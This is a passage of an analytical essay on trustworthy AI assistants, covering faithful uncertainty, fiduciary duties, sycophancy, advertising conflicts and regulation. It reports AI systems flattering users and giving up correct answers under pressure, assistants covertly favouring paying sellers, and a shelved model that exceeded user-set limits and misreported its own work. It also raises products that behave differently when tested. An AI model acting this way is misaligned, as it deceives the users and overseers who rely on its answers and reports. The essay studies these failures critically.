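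A reply's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence across its claims. The blunt reply scores 0.75 and the hedged one scores 1. Unlike calibration, which only has to hold on average, perfect faithfulness requires the wording of every claim to match the confidence in it.

Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging faithfulness evenly across the range of confidence levels. An assistant that always sounds certain scores 0.5, and they report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. But an assistant that presented every claim as 50% likely to be true would be off by 0.25 on average and so score 0.75, better than current models, even though its hedges would carry no information. A high score is good evidence of faithfulness only if the assistant's wording also varies with its confidence.

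As a rough illustration, suppose the assistant in the simulation hedges the 59 answers below the threshold instead of withholding them. The user then sees all 59, of which 39 are right and 20 are wrong. This is a large gain if she can check them, but otherwise she knows only that about two in three are right. Either way, she still receives the five wrong answers above the threshold in firm wording.

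Critics may object that people like decisive answers and find constant hedging irritating. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal isn't meant for creative work, where invention is welcome, and that hedges can be unobtrusive. An assistant could flag one date or one line of code as uncertain without hedging the rest of its answer. This deals with the irritation, but training can still discourage hedging. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies. If people asking about an appeal deadline rate firm replies more highly, training will push the assistant towards firmness in cases where a hedge matters. Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that this stage of training makes models more overconfident.

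### Errors the assistant would repeat

On this definition, an assistant is confident if it would give the same answer again. Suppose a court has cut its deadline for appeals from 28 days to 21, and nearly everything the assistant learned about the deadline predates the change. The assistant will say 28 days every time. Faithful wording then means saying so firmly, and someone who relies on the answer will miss her deadline without any warning. Yona and colleagues call errors like this honest mistakes and accept that only more knowledge can remove them.

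The doctor analogy fails for these errors. Patients want a doctor's certainty to depend on what is wrong with them. When a good doctor says she is certain, she means that the scan or the blood test supports her diagnosis, not just that she would repeat it tomorrow. A quack who blames every illness on the liver is consistent, so by this standard he could announce each diagnosis with complete confidence and still count as faithful.

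Yona and colleagues accept this weakness in return for feasibility. A model can't compare its answers with the world, but its tendency to repeat an answer is a fact about the model. They therefore argue that developers could, in principle, train it to detect an internal confidence of 0.6 and express that in words. That may be right, but the user benefits only if the answers the model would repeat are right more often than the ones it wouldn't, so discrimination still matters. Faithful uncertainty makes poor discrimination less harmful, because the model hedges a right answer that looks doubtful instead of withholding it, but it doesn't help with wrong answers that look certain.

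### Whether wording can follow confidence

Recent experiments suggest that even matching a model's words to its internal confidence is harder than it sounds. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They estimated a model's confidence from its internal activity, from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, and by restarting the reasoning at a given step ten times to see whether the model took the same step again.

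The three methods often disagreed about the same piece of reasoning. Across whole chains, the firmness of the wording correlated at 0.63 with the word probabilities but at only 0.10 with the results of restarting, the method closest to Yona and colleagues' definition. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may not have a single signal of uncertainty for their words to match. If so, "faithful" means little unless we specify which signal the words should match. Yona and colleagues choose repeatability, which is at least easy for a user to understand. But an assistant faithful to it could still sound more or less certain than its other signals warranted.

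Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to reason. On difficult science questions, the decisiveness of one Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, as estimated from internal activity, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had learned to write as if it were hesitating and correcting itself, even though its estimated confidence hadn't fallen. Yona and colleagues had already warned that models may learn to express doubt in ways that don't reflect their actual uncertainty.

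Even so, Yona and colleagues cite other studies in which reasoning models were better at expressing their confidence, and treat this as a sign that the problem is tractable. Both findings could be correct, because Gani and colleagues scored the wording of the reasoning steps. Those steps might contain needless hesitation even when the final answer expresses the right amount of doubt. The final answer matters more to most users, although some people read the reasoning steps as evidence of careful thought.

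A model might also use hedging words in its own way. If its "perhaps" always went with 90% confidence, users could learn to read it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated each model's average internal confidence behind every hedging phrase on each of 11 sets of questions, then checked how well these averages predicted the model's confidence when it used the same phrases on new questions.

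The predictions were fairly good for new questions from the same set but usually worse for questions from a different set. GPT-5's average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but part of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan counted as a separate category. When they left these out, the agreement between rankings fell sharply for most models. So a user who learned what "I think" meant in an assistant's answers to trivia questions might misread it in answers about the law.

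Developers could try to train models to use these words consistently, but they would have to keep updating the training examples as the model changed. Yona and colleagues point out that the right amount of doubt depends on what the model currently knows, which changes during training. An example that teaches the model to say "I don't know" about something it has since learned teaches it to express a doubt it doesn't have.

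### What a warning is worth

Whether awareness of its limits matters more than accuracy in an assistant depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions. The user checks every answer that the assistant flags as doubtful and accepts the rest. Each check is a loss of 1 for her and fixes any error in the answer, while each error she misses is a loss of 10.

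In a hypothetical example, two assistants each answer 100 questions, and the burden on the user is 1 point for each flagged answer she checks and 10 for each error she misses. Assistant A gets 90 answers right and flags none, so she misses ten errors, for a total of 100 points. Assistant B gets only 80 right, but it flags 15 of its 20 errors, along with ten right answers. She checks those 25 answers and misses five errors, for a total of 75 points. She is better off with B, even though it makes twice as many errors.

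This depends on B flagging the answers that are likely to be wrong. If it flagged 25 answers at random, it would catch only about five of its errors, and the total cost would be 175. But B doesn't need exceptional self-knowledge, since the AUROC of its flags is about 0.81, within the range that Yona and colleagues report for existing methods.

B's advantage also disappears if A becomes accurate enough. Every error that A avoids saves the user 10, so the two assistants are equally good when A is right 92.5% of the time, and A is better above that. The stakes matter as well:

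| Cost of a missed error | Assistant A, checking nothing | Assistant B, checking the flagged answers | Either assistant, checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 125 | 100 |

If the loss from a missed error is less than 5, the user should choose A and check nothing. If it is more than 15, she should ignore the flags and check every answer, and then it makes no difference which assistant she uses. B's flags are most useful when the loss is between 5 and 15, or when it is higher but she can't check everything. The woman with chest pain can't correct an answer, so a flag helps her only if it comes with advice she can follow.

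The example also assumes that she checks flagged answers whichever assistant she uses. In practice, people may become less careful as an assistant improves. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its mistakes, which now tend to be plausible. If so, the few errors an improved assistant still makes could do more harm than its earlier, more obvious ones, which would strengthen the case for flags.

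Yona and colleagues say that companies already have strong incentives to make models more accurate and should keep doing so. This is their reply to sceptics who might worry that work on self-knowledge would take effort away from accuracy. They think there is still plenty of room for ordinary improvements in newer areas, such as understanding images. They add that a model with more knowledge and good self-knowledge is better than a model with either alone. In the example, if A kept its 90 right answers but flagged seven of its ten errors along with ten right answers, the cost would fall from 100 to 47.

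### Why search doesn't settle the matter

Yona and colleagues argue that giving an assistant access to a search engine makes self-knowledge *more* important. They agree that search means the model no longer has to contain every fact. It can look up the deadline for an appeal, for example, instead of remembering it. But the assistant then has to decide when to search, when it has found enough, and what to believe if a source contradicts what it learned in training. A model that can't judge its own uncertainty may look up things it already knows, or fail to look up things it doesn't.

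Some proponents of this view cite several studies in which search agents used their tools far more than they needed to. They also argue that ordinary tests miss the problem because they score only the final answer. An assistant that finds the right page gets full marks even if it would have relied on a wrong page just as readily.

The point about conflicting sources is persuasive. Suppose the assistant remembers a deadline of 21 days, but its search turns up an old blog post that gives 28. An assistant that believes whatever it reads will give the wrong deadline. One with good self-knowledge could recognise that it has strong grounds for 21 days, look for the court's own rules, and tell the user if it couldn't resolve the disagreement.

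The argument about when to search is weaker for high-stakes uses. A designer could make the assistant look up every legal deadline, however confident it was. Some of these searches would be unnecessary, but an unnecessary search does little harm compared with a lost appeal. Searching every time would also catch some errors that faithful uncertainty can't, because an assistant that searches only when it is in doubt will never look up a wrong deadline that it is sure of. If it comes across the correct deadline by accident, its confidence in the wrong one may lead it to reject the correct one.

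But fixed rules only work for questions the designer can anticipate. In an open-ended conversation, the assistant has to notice for itself when the stakes have risen. A web search could give it a list of possible causes for the woman's pain, but it would still need to recognise that it couldn't tell whether a muscle was the cause without an examination.

### Wisdom as well as calibration

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists who study wisdom, think self-knowledge should include this kind of judgement (*Imagining and building wise machines*, 2026). They define wisdom as a set of abilities for dealing with problems that calculation can't solve, such as those where values conflict, nobody knows the odds, or the situation is unlike anything the person has met before.

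They divide these abilities into two levels. Object-level strategies, including rules of thumb such as "avoid the worst-case scenario", suggest what to do. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones by helping a person find missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and check that the result makes sense. Intellectual humility, meaning awareness of what one does and doesn't know, is a metacognitive strategy. Others include seeking out different perspectives and deferring to people who know more.

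Johnson and colleagues also give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his expertise applies to this unusual case, and then adopts his view. Besides labelling her own opinion a hypothesis, she works out who could help and when to defer to him.

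An assistant with faithful uncertainty might tell the woman that it isn't sure whether her pain is muscular. One that behaved more like Daphne would also ask about other symptoms, recognise that it couldn't examine her, and send her to someone who could. The second reply is much more useful, and neither calibration nor faithfulness measures the difference.

For this reason, Johnson and colleagues think existing tests of machine metacognition, which mostly measure calibration, are too narrow. These tests are practical because they use questions with known answers, but many problems that call for wisdom have no agreed answer. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems detailed dilemmas and having experts score their reasoning as well as their conclusions. They also think society should introduce these systems slowly, since no test can fully predict how wisely a system will behave in the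 world.

Their case rests mainly on an analogy with people, and they acknowledge that much is unknown. Training usually rewards a model's output rather than the reasoning behind it, so it could produce a system that copies a wise person's decisions without sharing her judgement. They also say that current language models may lack the architecture for human-level metacognition, in which case no amount of training would be enough. Yona and colleagues' proposal is more modest and much easier to test, which is a considerable advantage when deciding whether a particular assistant is fit for use.

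Johnson and colleagues hope that wiser machines would also be more cooperative, because people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. That finding about people may not carry over to machines. A company could build an assistant that recognised the limits of its knowledge very accurately and still make it sound certain if users preferred that.

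## The view that an assistant must also serve the user's interests

An assistant can fail someone without saying anything false. Suppose a man asks for a hotel in Lisbon, and the assistant suggests three. It describes them accurately and admits that it isn't sure whether one of them has parking. But all three have paid its developer to be listed, and the assistant leaves out a better, cheaper hotel nearby that hasn't paid. It would still get full marks on tests of accuracy and calibration, because they score only what it says.

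Manzini and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and Google Research, use a similar example. A user thinks of his assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit him, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay. In their view, this assistant doesn't deserve his trust, however competent it is.

### Two parties to trust

Manzini and colleagues argue that someone who trusts an assistant is trusting both the assistant and its developer, and that each must be competent and aligned with her interests. The assistant must be able to do its job and must do it in a way that fits her values and interests. The developer needs the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to build one that serves her. Manzini and colleagues accept that a machine has no motives, so the assistant's alignment is a matter of how it behaves.

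| | Failure of competence | Failure of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It gives the wrong deadline for an appeal | It learned from a forum where laypeople discuss illness, and its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe |
| Developer | It can't tell whether its tests would catch dangerous medical advice | It takes money to favour certain hotels |

The forum example from Manzini and colleagues could just as easily count as incompetence, since better training data would fix it. With paid placement, however, a more capable assistant would only be better at selling the hotels, which is the main reason to treat alignment as a separate requirement.

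People may have poor reasons for assuming that an assistant serves their interests. Manzini and colleagues suggest that someone who asks an assistant for medical advice may expect it to be committed to her health, as she would expect of a doctor bound by professional duties. A friendly manner can have the same effect, even on people who know they are talking to a machine. Developers have a commercial reason to make their assistants friendly.

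### Being counted on as a reason

In 2012 Karen Jones, who had by then given up the goodwill account, defended a definition of trustworthiness that suits this view. B is trustworthy to A in some area if B is competent there and would treat A's counting on her to do something as a compelling reason to do it. B need not be fond of A, but she must be moved by A's dependence on her. The employer who treats his female staff well for the sake of his daydreams fails this test.

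People dispute whether software can treat anything as a reason, so the definition is easier to apply to the people who run a company. Suppose they learn that many users decide whether to go to hospital based on the assistant's answers. If they are trustworthy, they will spend money on safer answers for that reason alone, even if no customer would leave otherwise. Managers who act only once complaints threaten sales may do the same for a while, but users will lose that protection when the complaints stop.

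A developer could also build a rough imitation of this disposition into the assistant. If the woman with chest pain replied "Good, I'll go back to bed", the assistant could detect that she was about to act on its guess and urge her to ring the emergency line first.

Jones adds that trustworthiness involves more than this, because people also want those who are dependable to identify themselves, so that they know whom to trust. An honest developer needs some way to show users that it differs from a dishonest one.

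### What the user wants and what is good for her

Someone may count on an assistant to do something that is not in her interests. This problem is prominent in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, also from Google, in which Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that gather, judge and produce information with little supervision. They argue that such a system should be demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong, and disposed to behave as an intellectually honest person would, for instance by revising its claims when the evidence changes. Like Manzini and colleagues, they care about how the system behaves, whatever its inner states.

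The second of these properties, which they call falsifiability, means that the assistant should be able to set out its evidence, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would make its conclusion false. Hedging won't flag an out-of-date deadline that the assistant is sure of, but if the assistant names the rule and the date of the version it is using, a solicitor can look up the rule and find the mistake.

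Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models often give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. This matters little for the deadline, because the solicitor can check the rule. It matters more for a judgement such as whether a witness seems credible, where there may be nothing to look up.

Marchal and colleagues also want assistants to serve people's goals as thinkers, but these goals can conflict. A student may want her notes turned into an essay tonight and also want to learn to write essays. Marchal and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask what she thinks of the structure, if she is willing, instead of offering to write the whole essay. They also consider social goals. If someone wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat, an assistant that simply indulges his curiosity may make the theory look respectable. They propose that assistants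 by default add context in such cases and leave the user in control.

This gives developers a good deal of power, because they decide what counts as a user's long-term interest. Some users will find the extra context irrelevant or pedantic, as Marchal and colleagues admit. A developer could also claim to be acting for the user's good when it was protecting itself, for example by having the assistant refuse awkward legal questions.

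### The duty of loyalty

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) explains that the law already holds doctors and lawyers to a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act in the best interests of patients or clients who can't easily judge their work. The core of this duty is loyalty, which forbids advisers from profiting at a client's expense without her consent. Honest mistakes don't breach the duty, but a doctor who recommends a drug trial, for instance, should tell the patient if he has a financial interest in the drug.

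Erickson notes that conversational AI currently owes users no such duty, but argues that it should when companies design it to seem like a personal adviser. The AI would then have to disclose conflicts of interest, protect what users tell it, and be willing to tell users when they are mistaken. Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by saying that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it.

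Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, also places the duty on the developer, and works it out in more detail. He starts from three facts about long-term use of an assistant: the developer controls things that matter to the user's welfare, the user can't protect herself against the developer's choices, and she comes to depend on the developer as she confides in the assistant and adapts it to her needs. He argues that the relationship is fiduciary because the developer has undertaken to act for her. Whatever the terms of service say, the developer does this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned, which invites her to rely on it.

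Lange derives four duties from this:

- **Loyalty** forbids the developer to put its own interests above the user's.
- **Care** requires it to look for harms that she can't see herself, such as delusions that deepen over weeks of conversation.
- **Candour** requires it to tell her what she needs to know, including when it changes the assistant.
- **Good faith** limits the grounds on which it may make such changes.

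The last of these limits the paternalism that Marchal and colleagues' proposal might invite. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because the developer thinks this is better for people. The developer announces the change in advance and expects to lose business over it. Lange thinks the developer still wrongs users who had set up the assistant to work differently, even if it is right about what is good for them.

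A developer can also breach loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest compromised her judgement. For the same reason, good test results can't show that a developer is loyal. Even if the man's three hotels happened to be the best in Lisbon, his adviser would still have had a reason to recommend them regardless of their quality.

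Lange's account covers the woman with chest pain only if she has used the assistant for some time. He says that a general-purpose assistant qualifies if someone has used it for months and confided in it, but a stranger who asks one urgent question has not come to rely on it in that way. This seems a serious gap for high-stakes uses, since a first-time user may be in more danger than a regular user and know less about the assistant's faults. Erickson's version would cover the woman more easily because it depends on how the company presents the assistant.

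Critics of earlier proposals to treat technology companies as fiduciaries, which covered digital platforms in general, argued that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty on such a scale, and that the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his account to long-term use of assistants and offering it as an addition to regulation. That helps with the third objection but leaves much of the first, because companies that sell assistants also want people to keep using them.

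### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, in which an assistant tells people what pleases them rather than what is accurate, is the best-studied conflict of this kind. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. This figure doesn't measure how often the models were wrong, because agreement isn't always flattery and the human answers aren't necessarily right. In the team's three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and make amends.

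The 2025 preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reports that in one experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on the study's scale, than people who had talked to a less flattering one. Their intention to repair the relationship was half a point lower. Yet their trust in the model's ability and morals was about 0.4 points higher, and they were keener to use it again. These results show that people can trust an assistant more when it serves them less well. Participants gave the ratings soon after a conversation, though, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later lost a friend.

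Self-knowledge doesn't solve this problem, because an assistant may have the right answer and still withhold it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment with medical and mathematical questions in which models gave way to the user in 58% of cases. In 15%, they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed. Another study it reviews found signs that models override facts they have learned in order to agree. If the woman with chest pain says she is sure it's only a muscle, a sycophantic assistant is most likely to give in just when she most needs it to disagree.

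Sycophancy is not obviously disloyal. Lange traces it partly to training assistants on people's ratings, which tend to favour agreement, and this would happen even in a company with no interest in keeping people talking. He treats relying on such ratings as a failure of care at first, which becomes disloyalty if the company knows about the flaw and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce use. The distinction is sensible, but outsiders can apply it only if they can find out what the company knew and why it acted as it did.

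Lange also doubts that warnings can do much, because people told at sign-up that an assistant tends to flatter them will forget it or assume the current conversation is an exception. He concludes that the assistant has to be candid in the conversation itself.

### Advertising

With advertising, the conflict is over whom the developer is working for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping assistant with a system prompt, a set of company instructions that the shopper doesn't see. The company uses it to make the assistant prefer certain sellers even when others charge less, so the assistant is working partly for the company. Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, the shopper is harmed because he doesn't get the full benefit of what is done in his name.

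The simplest remedy is disclosure. Erickson suggests that a platform funded by payday lenders should disclose this when someone asks about business loans. This would help a shopper, who can compare prices elsewhere, more than someone in debt who has nobody else to ask. The person in debt would learn that the advice might be biased, but not how.

A developer could go further and promise to keep adverts separate from answers. If it kept the promise, the man would get an honest list of hotels with a labelled advert beside it. But the developer would still earn more the longer people talked, so it would still have a reason to make the assistant agreeable. Lange argues that a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from affecting its judgement. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. He recommends separating the staff responsible for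 engagement figures from those who decide how the assistant behaves, and keeping records that outsiders can review. He doubts this is enough at present, because companies train assistants to improve the same measures that earn them money.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents may use people's confidential information to produce personalised marketing. The widower who writes to an assistant at night would presumably feel betrayed if it used his messages to sell him a funeral plan, even if the plan was good value.

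### A model that was capable enough

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests the model also gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

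A lack of competence didn't cause the problem, and competence may even have contributed to it, since OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. If an assistant fails to file a user's appeal, wrongly reporting that it succeeded could be worse than the failure itself, because the user would have no reason to try again before the deadline.

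The decision is some evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over alignment. It is weaker evidence that the company would put users' interests above its own, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work also endangers the company that sells it. How OpenAI handles flattery and hidden advertising would be a harder test, since both can be profitable.

### Whether users can tell

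The obvious objection to requiring alignment is that users can't observe it. They eventually discover a wrong deadline, but the man in Lisbon may enjoy his stay and never hear of the better hotel. Lange points out that users have no access to an assistant's training data or to the tests its developer ran. Research on sycophancy also suggests that people's impressions can mislead them. In one experiment that *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reviews, participants rated sycophantic models as less biased.

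Manzini and colleagues reply that evidence about the developer can stand in for what users can't see. They look for this evidence at three levels. When designing the assistant, the developer should test for accidental misalignment and study how features such as a friendly manner affect people's trust. As an organisation, it should publish its principles, have teams independent of the builders test the models, and monitor what happens after release. They also want outside bodies to check the developer's claims and give users a means of redress, because a company has commercial aims and may have good reasons for secrecy. They describe this evidence as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof.

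Some of these signals are much easier to fake than others. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses signalling theory, which studies how messages come to carry information between parties with different interests. People can learn little from a company's statement by itself that it will behave ethically, because an unethical company can say the same. Such statements are informative only if the companies that make them also tend to behave ethically. Costly signals are harder to fake, but Rosenstock notes that a company may not be able to afford them and stay competitive.

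This applies to the documents in which developers describe how their assistants should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents state aims, and a company can sincerely want an honest assistant while its training rewards flattery. They help users mainly by giving outsiders something to test. If a developer writes that its assistant shouldn't flatter people, researchers can measure whether it does, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues did without knowing what any developer intended.

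Behavioural tests can't settle everything, because a product may behave differently during testing. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a betrayal of customers' trust. The company's diesel cars had passed official tests because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. A driver could not have discovered this by driving the car. The woman with chest pain is no better placed to investigate her assistant's developer, so she has to hope that someone with access to the developer's records has already done so.

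## The view that trustworthiness means meeting set obligations

Airline passengers know as little about the aircraft manufacturer's motives as the woman with chest pain knows about those of her assistant's developer. Passengers board anyway because an aviation authority has approved the design, the pilots hold licences, and investigators will look into any crash. On most international flights, the airline must also compensate injured passengers up to a set amount even if it did nothing wrong. Patients have similar confidence in hospitals, where doctors need a licence and anyone harmed by carelessness can complain or sue.

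Some people think AI should earn trust on the same terms. Rules set out what a system and its developer must do, inspectors certify that they do it, and people who are harmed can get redress. The developer's motives then matter much less, because every company has to pass the same inspection. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a review of research on fairness, accountability and transparency, found growing interest in building trust in such structures to make up for people's low trust in organisations.

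Aircraft are easier to certify than assistants, though. Authorities can define a safe landing and learn from decades of accident reports, and manufacturers need new approval for major design changes. Nobody has defined a safe answer to every question people might ask an assistant, and developers update assistants often. The view therefore depends on whether anyone can write obligations that fit an assistant, and whether someone independent can check that it meets them.

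### Two lists of requirements

The expert group behind the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and spelled this out in seven requirements. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, named seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The two lists overlap a good deal:

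| Subject | EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate item |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Openness and accountability | Transparency; accountability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
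| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item |

Neither list includes self-knowledge, but both documents cover it in their details. Under technical robustness, the EU group wrote that a system should be able to indicate how likely errors are if it can't avoid them. Under transparency, it wanted developers to tell users about a system's limitations. NIST expects organisations to document the limits of a system's knowledge and to show that the system can fail safely if used beyond those limits.

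Yona and colleagues would want more than this. A developer could arguably satisfy the EU wording by putting the same "60% sure" beside every answer. NIST's idea of failing safely would help the woman with chest pain more, since it could include sending her to the emergency line.

Both documents are voluntary. The EU group turned its requirements into a checklist in 2020, but developers fill it in themselves. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) criticises this self-assessment as subjective. The paper also compares the seven requirements with ten reviews of AI ethics principles and finds that every requirement matches a principle that recurs in the reviews. One common principle, professional responsibility, is missing from the EU list, although it is a large part of why patients rely on doctors.

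In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its framework. NIST says the revision is still in progress, so the seven characteristics from 2023 stand for now. The White House's instruction wasn't based on any discovery about which systems deserve trust, and it shows how easily a government can edit such a list if nobody has explained why each item belongs on it.

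### What an AI system is for

The philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) object in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that lists of what makes AI trustworthy don't explain why their items belong together. Even a list that had classified every system correctly so far might fail on an unusual one, because nobody would know why it had worked. Simion and Kelp also doubt that such lists distinguish trustworthiness from mere reliability.

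On this view, an AI system is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, which come from its functions. The view doesn't require the system to have a conscience. We can say that a heart should beat at a certain rate because its function is to pump blood. The stronger a system's disposition to meet its obligations, the more trustworthy it is. The context determines which tasks count and how strong the disposition has to be before people can simply call the system "trustworthy".

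An artefact's design function is what its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function is the useful effect of earlier examples that helps explain why that kind of artefact still exists. A knife has the function of cutting in both senses, but the two functions can differ. Suppose a developer designs a cancer-detecting system that can't recognise the most common tumours. It works as intended, but systems of this kind continue to exist because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp think the etiological function overrides the design function in such a case, so the system isn't trustworthy.

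This is an advantage over Hawley's commitment account, at least if a machine's commitments come only from its design. Simion and Kelp also point out that a self-driving car that refused every destination would never break a commitment, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

A system's function can also explain why a requirement belongs on the list for one system and not for another. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because, to improve their scores, people need to know why a lender rejected them. Simion and Kelp think explaining results to patients matters less for a diagnostic system, because patients would understand little of a complicated diagnosis. That conclusion seems hasty, since patients can often understand the main reason for a diagnosis and may need it to decide about treatment.

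The account is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, notes that people often use ChatGPT to find facts, but says that OpenAI optimised it for fluent conversation, even when that made it less accurate. He was writing about an early version, and developers now test their assistants for accuracy too. But good answers may not be the only reason assistants continue to exist. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people were more eager to return to a flattering model. If flattery is another reason, it might be one of the assistants' functions, and a sycophantic assistant would then be meeting an obligation by flattering users.

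Simion and Kelp could reply that a function has to bring some benefit and that flattery leaves people worse off. But flattery may well benefit the company, and their account doesn't settle whose benefit counts.

Carter makes a similar point about YouTube's recommender system. Its designers optimised it to keep people watching, and researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy videos. If keeping people watching counts as a function, the recommender is fully trustworthy as long as it does so. Simion and Kelp could avoid this conclusion by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as finding tumours. But then they couldn't call a good programming assistant trustworthy, because its function is to write useful code.

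Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that the recommender is trustworthy, but only at keeping people watching. It isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered, and who is a trustworthy gang member however wicked the act. On their view, moral norms govern whether and how people should use or modify the recommender, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

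The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" much less useful as a safeguard. An assistant could count as trustworthy because it holds a fluent conversation, and still give dangerous advice about chest pain. Kelp and Simion also consider the rival proposal that a system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. An assistant that takes over part of a helpline nurse's work would then have some of the nurse's obligations, such as telling callers when they need an examination.

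Kelp and Simion object that machines have replaced people in factories too, and that it would be odd to hold those machines to moral norms. But the norm could be a standard that the developer has to make the assistant meet, rather than a moral demand on the machine. For a general-purpose assistant, this seems more workable than looking for a single function, because people already know a good deal about what, for example, a helpline nurse should do.

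### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its strictest general duties on a system's intended purpose, which the provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. High-risk purposes include setting health insurance premiums, sorting emergency calls and helping judges to research the law. AI can also count as high-risk in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

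Providers must ensure that high-risk systems are appropriately accurate throughout their life. They must supply instructions that state each system's accuracy, its limitations, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could do harm. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

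These duties mostly concern the limits of the system as a whole and don't expressly require it to signal doubt about a particular output. The instructions go to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A health insurer would receive the instructions, but its customers wouldn't, and neither would the woman at home asking about her chest.

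If the developer of her assistant offers it for general use and excludes medical purposes, the Act's high-risk duties may not apply, however many people ask it about symptoms. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but they mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. Simion and Kelp's account gives a reason to look past a disclaimer in the terms of service. If people keep using assistants partly because they get useful answers about their health, then giving such answers is one of an assistant's functions.

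The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, providers will be able to assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, although national authorities can investigate them later. This is much weaker than the approval an airliner needs before it carries passengers.

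### Acceptable risk

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Act's approach, a system is trustworthy if its risks are low enough to accept. They think this view of trust is too simple and doubt the law will produce the public trust the EU has promised. People might distrust a system that deserves trust, or trust one that doesn't.

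A regulator might accept the remaining errors in the health insurer's system because the system makes insurance cheaper overall, but a customer whose premium doubles because of an error could reasonably say that the system doesn't deserve her trust.

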